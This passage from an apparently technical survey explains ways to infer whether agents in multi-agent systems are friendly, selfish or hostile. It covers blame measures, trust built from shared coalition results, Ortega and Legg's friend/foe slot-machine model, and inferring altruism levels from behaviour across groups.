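where δ is how much more likely the action made the outcome, according to the agent's beliefs beforehand, c is the extra cost of the alternative (or zero if it was no dearer), and N determines how far cost is an excuse. The alternative that gives the highest figure determines the agent's degree of blame. If A believes that sending at full rate raises the chance of B missing a deadline from 10% to 90%, then δ is 0.8. With N at 10, the blame is 0.64 if backing off would have cost A 2, and 0.16 if it would have cost 8. This resembles the 2005 condition that an adversarial agent gives up little by choosing better, but without a sharp cut-off. Someone still has to choose N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also excuse ignorance only if the agent's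 beliefs were reasonable, so an agent could not escape blame by refusing to look.

*MDP-Based Analysis of Agent Interactions* proposes a way to rule out intention without examining individual acts. It considers agents that move through a shared set of states and do not know one another's rewards. For each agent, it identifies the states in which that agent's reward depends on what happens next. It argues that if two agents have no such states in common, neither has any reason to help or hinder the other, so any effect between them is accidental. For example, two warehouse robots that block each other's paths may each only be trying to work efficiently.

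The condition can mislead when agents exchange help. Suppose A's payoff depends only on odd days and B's only on even days, and A can help B on even days and B can help A on odd days. They have no reward-relevant states in common, but each may deliberately help the other to get help back. The condition is also of little use for inferring hostility if "reward" means only an agent's own payoff, since a program may deliberately harm another whose gains and losses never affect its own. If the reward includes the program's attitude to others, the operator has to estimate that attitude before using the condition.

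### Trust built from shared results

Agents in an open system often see even less than this, because several of them act together and only the joint result is visible. Pěchouček tested a model of trust for such cases in a simulation where transport companies on an island form temporary coalitions to carry cargo. A defector secretly tells robbers about its coalition's plans, and in return the robbers pay the defector and leave its vehicles alone. When cargo disappears, every member of the coalition, including the defector, receives less for the delivery. Robbers also attack at random, so a loss doesn't prove that anyone defected.

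After each delivery, a company scales its own payoff from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best it could expect. It then squares this number, so a scaled payoff of 0.5 becomes a score of 0.25. In the experiments, the company gave the same score to every member of the coalition, including itself. A company's trust in a partner is the average of that partner's scores, together with a range that reflects how much they vary.

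The company knows it has not defected, so its own average shows how well an honest member does under local conditions. If we ignore the spread in the partner's scores, the company trusts a partner whose average is no more than half a standard deviation below its own. Suppose a partner averages 0.6 and the standard deviation of the company's own scores is 0.2. A company with an average of 0.8 would reject that partner, while one with an average of 0.5 would accept it. The model can therefore adjust to a dangerous region without anyone setting a new threshold.

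Pěchouček ran the simulation with an alliance of ten companies and another of six, each containing one defector. The more often robbers attacked at random, the harder the defector was to find.

| Successful attacks that involved a defector | Alliance of ten | Alliance of six |
|---|---|---|
| All | Excluded the defector | Excluded the defector |
| About 54% | Most members stopped trusting it | No test |
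| 29% | Most members rejected it, but more slowly | Most members rejected it, but more slowly |
| 20% | Usually found it, by a narrow margin | Failed to exclude it |

The small alliance probably failed because its members worked with the defector too often. Suppose a coalition scores 0.9 on average without the defector and 0.5 with it. A company that works with the defector in a quarter of its coalitions calculates an average of 0.8 for itself, which is 0.3 above the defector's. If it works with the defector in three quarters of them, its own average falls to 0.6, only 0.1 above the defector's, and it then blames the losses on a dangerous environment.

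The model is practical because each company needs to know only its own payoffs, but this also limits what companies can infer from trust scores. A low score shows that deliveries go badly when a partner takes part, but not whether the partner is hostile, wants the robbers' money or employs bad drivers. Pěchouček treats willingness to cooperate as the opposite of adversariality, and acknowledges that a partner's trust score may be lower than its willingness because the partner lacks ability. To tell a selfish defector from a hostile one, the other companies would have to know how much the robbers pay.

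The score can even change in the wrong direction. The robbers spare the defector's vehicles, so if those vehicles carry most of the cargo, the defection may make the delivery more successful, and the other members would then trust the defector more.

### Friends and foes by their reactions

An agent can also look at whether its environment responds to its behaviour. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) listed detecting friendly and adversarial intentions in an environment as one of eight problems in AI safety. In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018), who had both worked on the earlier paper, call an environment friendly or adversarial according to how it reacts to an agent's private strategy, as if it had spied on the agent.

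Their objective function is

J = E[U] − (1/κ) · D(P_X, Q_X) − (1/β) · D(P_Z, Q_Z).

E[U] is the agent's expected payoff. Q_X and Q_Z are the default strategies of the agent and the environment, and P_X and P_Z are the strategies they actually use. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent chooses P_X to maximise J, and κ sets how far it can move from its default.

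The sign of β gives the environment's attitude. If β is positive, the environment also makes J as large as possible, so it helps the agent. If β is negative, it makes J as small as possible. The further β is from zero, the further the environment can move from its default. Its best response gives each option z a probability proportional to

Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)),

where U(z) is what the agent would get on average if the environment chose z. When β is zero, the environment keeps to its default whatever the agent does.

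Ortega and Legg illustrate this with two-armed slot machines. In each round, the machine secretly places a reward of 1 behind one arm, and the agent gets it by pulling that arm. By default, the reward is behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. The agent flipped a coin to choose an arm in each of 1,000 rounds. In another 1,000 rounds, it pulled arm 1 for the first 500 and arm 2 for the rest. The formula gives these average rewards.

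| Machine | β | Always arm 1 | Always arm 2 | Half of each, in fixed order | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The agent pulls each arm about half the time under both strategies, so only the predictability of its pulls differs. A friendly machine can use that predictability to help the agent, and an adversarial one to harm it. If the agent chooses by coin flip, neither machine can help or harm it, because each placement of the reward is equally good for the agent.

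The agent has to vary its strategy to learn the machine's attitude. If it only pulls arm 1 and wins 20% of the time, the machine may be adversarial, or it may be indifferent and favour arm 2. Pulling arm 2 distinguishes the two cases, because an indifferent machine would pay out 80% of the time (the two rates must add up to 1) and the adversarial one only 36%.

The agent can also compare rounds in which it pulled the same arm under different strategies. With the adversarial machine, the reward is behind arm 1 in 40% of the rounds in which the agent flips a coin and pulls arm 1, and in 20% of the rounds when it always pulls arm 1. If the machine couldn't anticipate the agent's strategy, the two percentages should be the same. Ortega and Legg suggest measuring directly how the reward's location depends on the strategy, or estimating β and the default together from past rounds. Estimating them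 over many rounds requires further assumptions, for example that the machine's attitude and default stay the same.

The agent needs to know its own payoffs but not the environment's, so β describes how the environment reacts, not what it prefers. In the link-sharing game, a selfish B and a hostile B both send at full rate whatever A does, so both look indifferent. A selfish opponent at rock–paper–scissors looks like a foe, and a selfish driver choosing which side of the road to use looks like a friend, because each serves its own interest by reacting to the other player.

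### When payoffs are private

The observer could interpret the choice between (4, 6) and (5, 0) only by knowing both agents' payoffs. A's choices depend on the sum u_A + α · u_B, and many combinations of payoffs and weights give the same sum. If A picks option 1 over option 2 and the observer knows neither agent's payoffs, the observer cannot infer α from that choice.

| Explanation | A's payoffs from options 1 and 2 | B's payoffs from options 1 and 2 | α | A's effective utilities |
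|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is altruistic | 4 and 5 | 6 and 0 | 0.5 | 7 and 5 |
| A is selfish | 7 and 5 | Any | 0 | 7 and 5 |
| A is hostile | 4 and 5 | −6 and 0 | −0.5 | 7 and 5 |

An observer could not distinguish the three explanations from any amount of data on A's choices between these options. Learning that A's payoffs are 4 and 5 would rule out selfishness, but not altruism or hostility. Learning only that B's payoffs are 6 and 0 would rule out none of the three, since a hostile A that got 10 from option 1 and 5 from option 2 would also have effective utilities of 7 and 5. The observer needs both agents' payoffs, or some other evidence about them.

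Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, obtain that evidence by watching the same agents in different groups. B's own behaviour shows what B wants. If A then works with C, who wants something else, an altruistic A will change what it does to suit C, while an A that simply enjoys the activity will have less reason to. In their model, agent i maximises

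r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) · Σ r_k,

where r_i is its private reward, n is the size of the group, and λ_i is its altruism level. The altruism weight on each other member is therefore λ_i/(n − 1), which equals λ_i in a group of two.

They prove that observing one group is generally not enough. Even if the observer knows every agent's altruism level, different private rewards can lead to the same behaviour in a single group. But if there are n + 1 agents, the observer sees each of them in two groups, and the members of the two groups behave differently enough, in a precise mathematical sense, then their behaviour determines every altruism level exactly and every private reward up to an added constant. In the best case, three groups are enough. For example, three agents who work in pairs can form three pairs, and each agent appears in two of them.

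The result depends on strong assumptions. The agents must know one another's private rewards, even though the observer does not. An agent's altruism level must be the same towards everyone, which excludes a company that helps its partner and sabotages its rival. The agents must also play a particular kind of equilibrium, in which they make mistakes but make worse ones less often.

The proof also fixes the units of reward by assuming that all agents are equally prone to mistakes, so a more consistent agent appears to have more at stake. Suppose A and B work as a pair, and B is twice as consistent as the model assumes. The observer would then overestimate B's rewards by a factor of two and, to compensate, estimate A's altruism towards B at half its true value. The estimate of A's altruism would still have the right sign, but its size would depend on a comparison between the agents that their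 behaviour alone cannot justify.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two methods on random three-player games with 512 states and five actions per player. The true altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. Both methods received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or spread over the four groups of three that four agents can form. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

| Method | Error in altruism, one group | Error in altruism, four groups |
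|---|---|---|
| Estimate behaviour first, then find rewards that make it nearly optimal | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Assume the equilibrium and fit rewards to it directly | 0.059 | 0.040 |

Watching several groups helped the first method much more than the direct method. The direct method did well even with one group, probably in part because the simulated agents played the equilibrium it assumes. MAMQL, an earlier method that uses only one group, had an error of 0.855.

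In a second test, three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen. One chef got a reward for delivering meals, another for cooking them, and the third for both. All were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, and might block one another's way to the cooking pot. Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated the chefs' private rewards and used them to build an AI partner with any desired altruism level. When they used recordings from all three pairs, the partner affected its colleague almost exactly as intended.

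With MAMQL's estimates instead, raising the AI partner's altruism level did not make the chef better off, and sometimes made the chef worse off, because the partner acted on a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted.

Real agents can make the same mistake, because they often don't know one another's rewards either. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents that could see what the others did but not what rewards they received. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then judged the others' situations by what it would have received in their place. In a game where some agents must pull a lever, at a loss to themselves, so that the others can leave a room, these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. But the main experiments rewarded every agent for the same events, so each agent could reliably judge the others' rewards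 by its own.

When tastes differ, an altruist may misjudge what someone else wants and look hostile, even to an observer who knows all the payoffs. Suppose A chooses between (4, 0) and (5, 6), but wrongly believes that B would get 6 from the first option and 0 from the second. If A puts a weight of 0.5 on B's payoff, A picks the first option to help B. An observer who assumes that A knows what B wants concludes that the weight is below −1/6. Telling A what B actually gets would help to distinguish the two explanations, because an altruistic A would switch to the second option and a hostile A would not.
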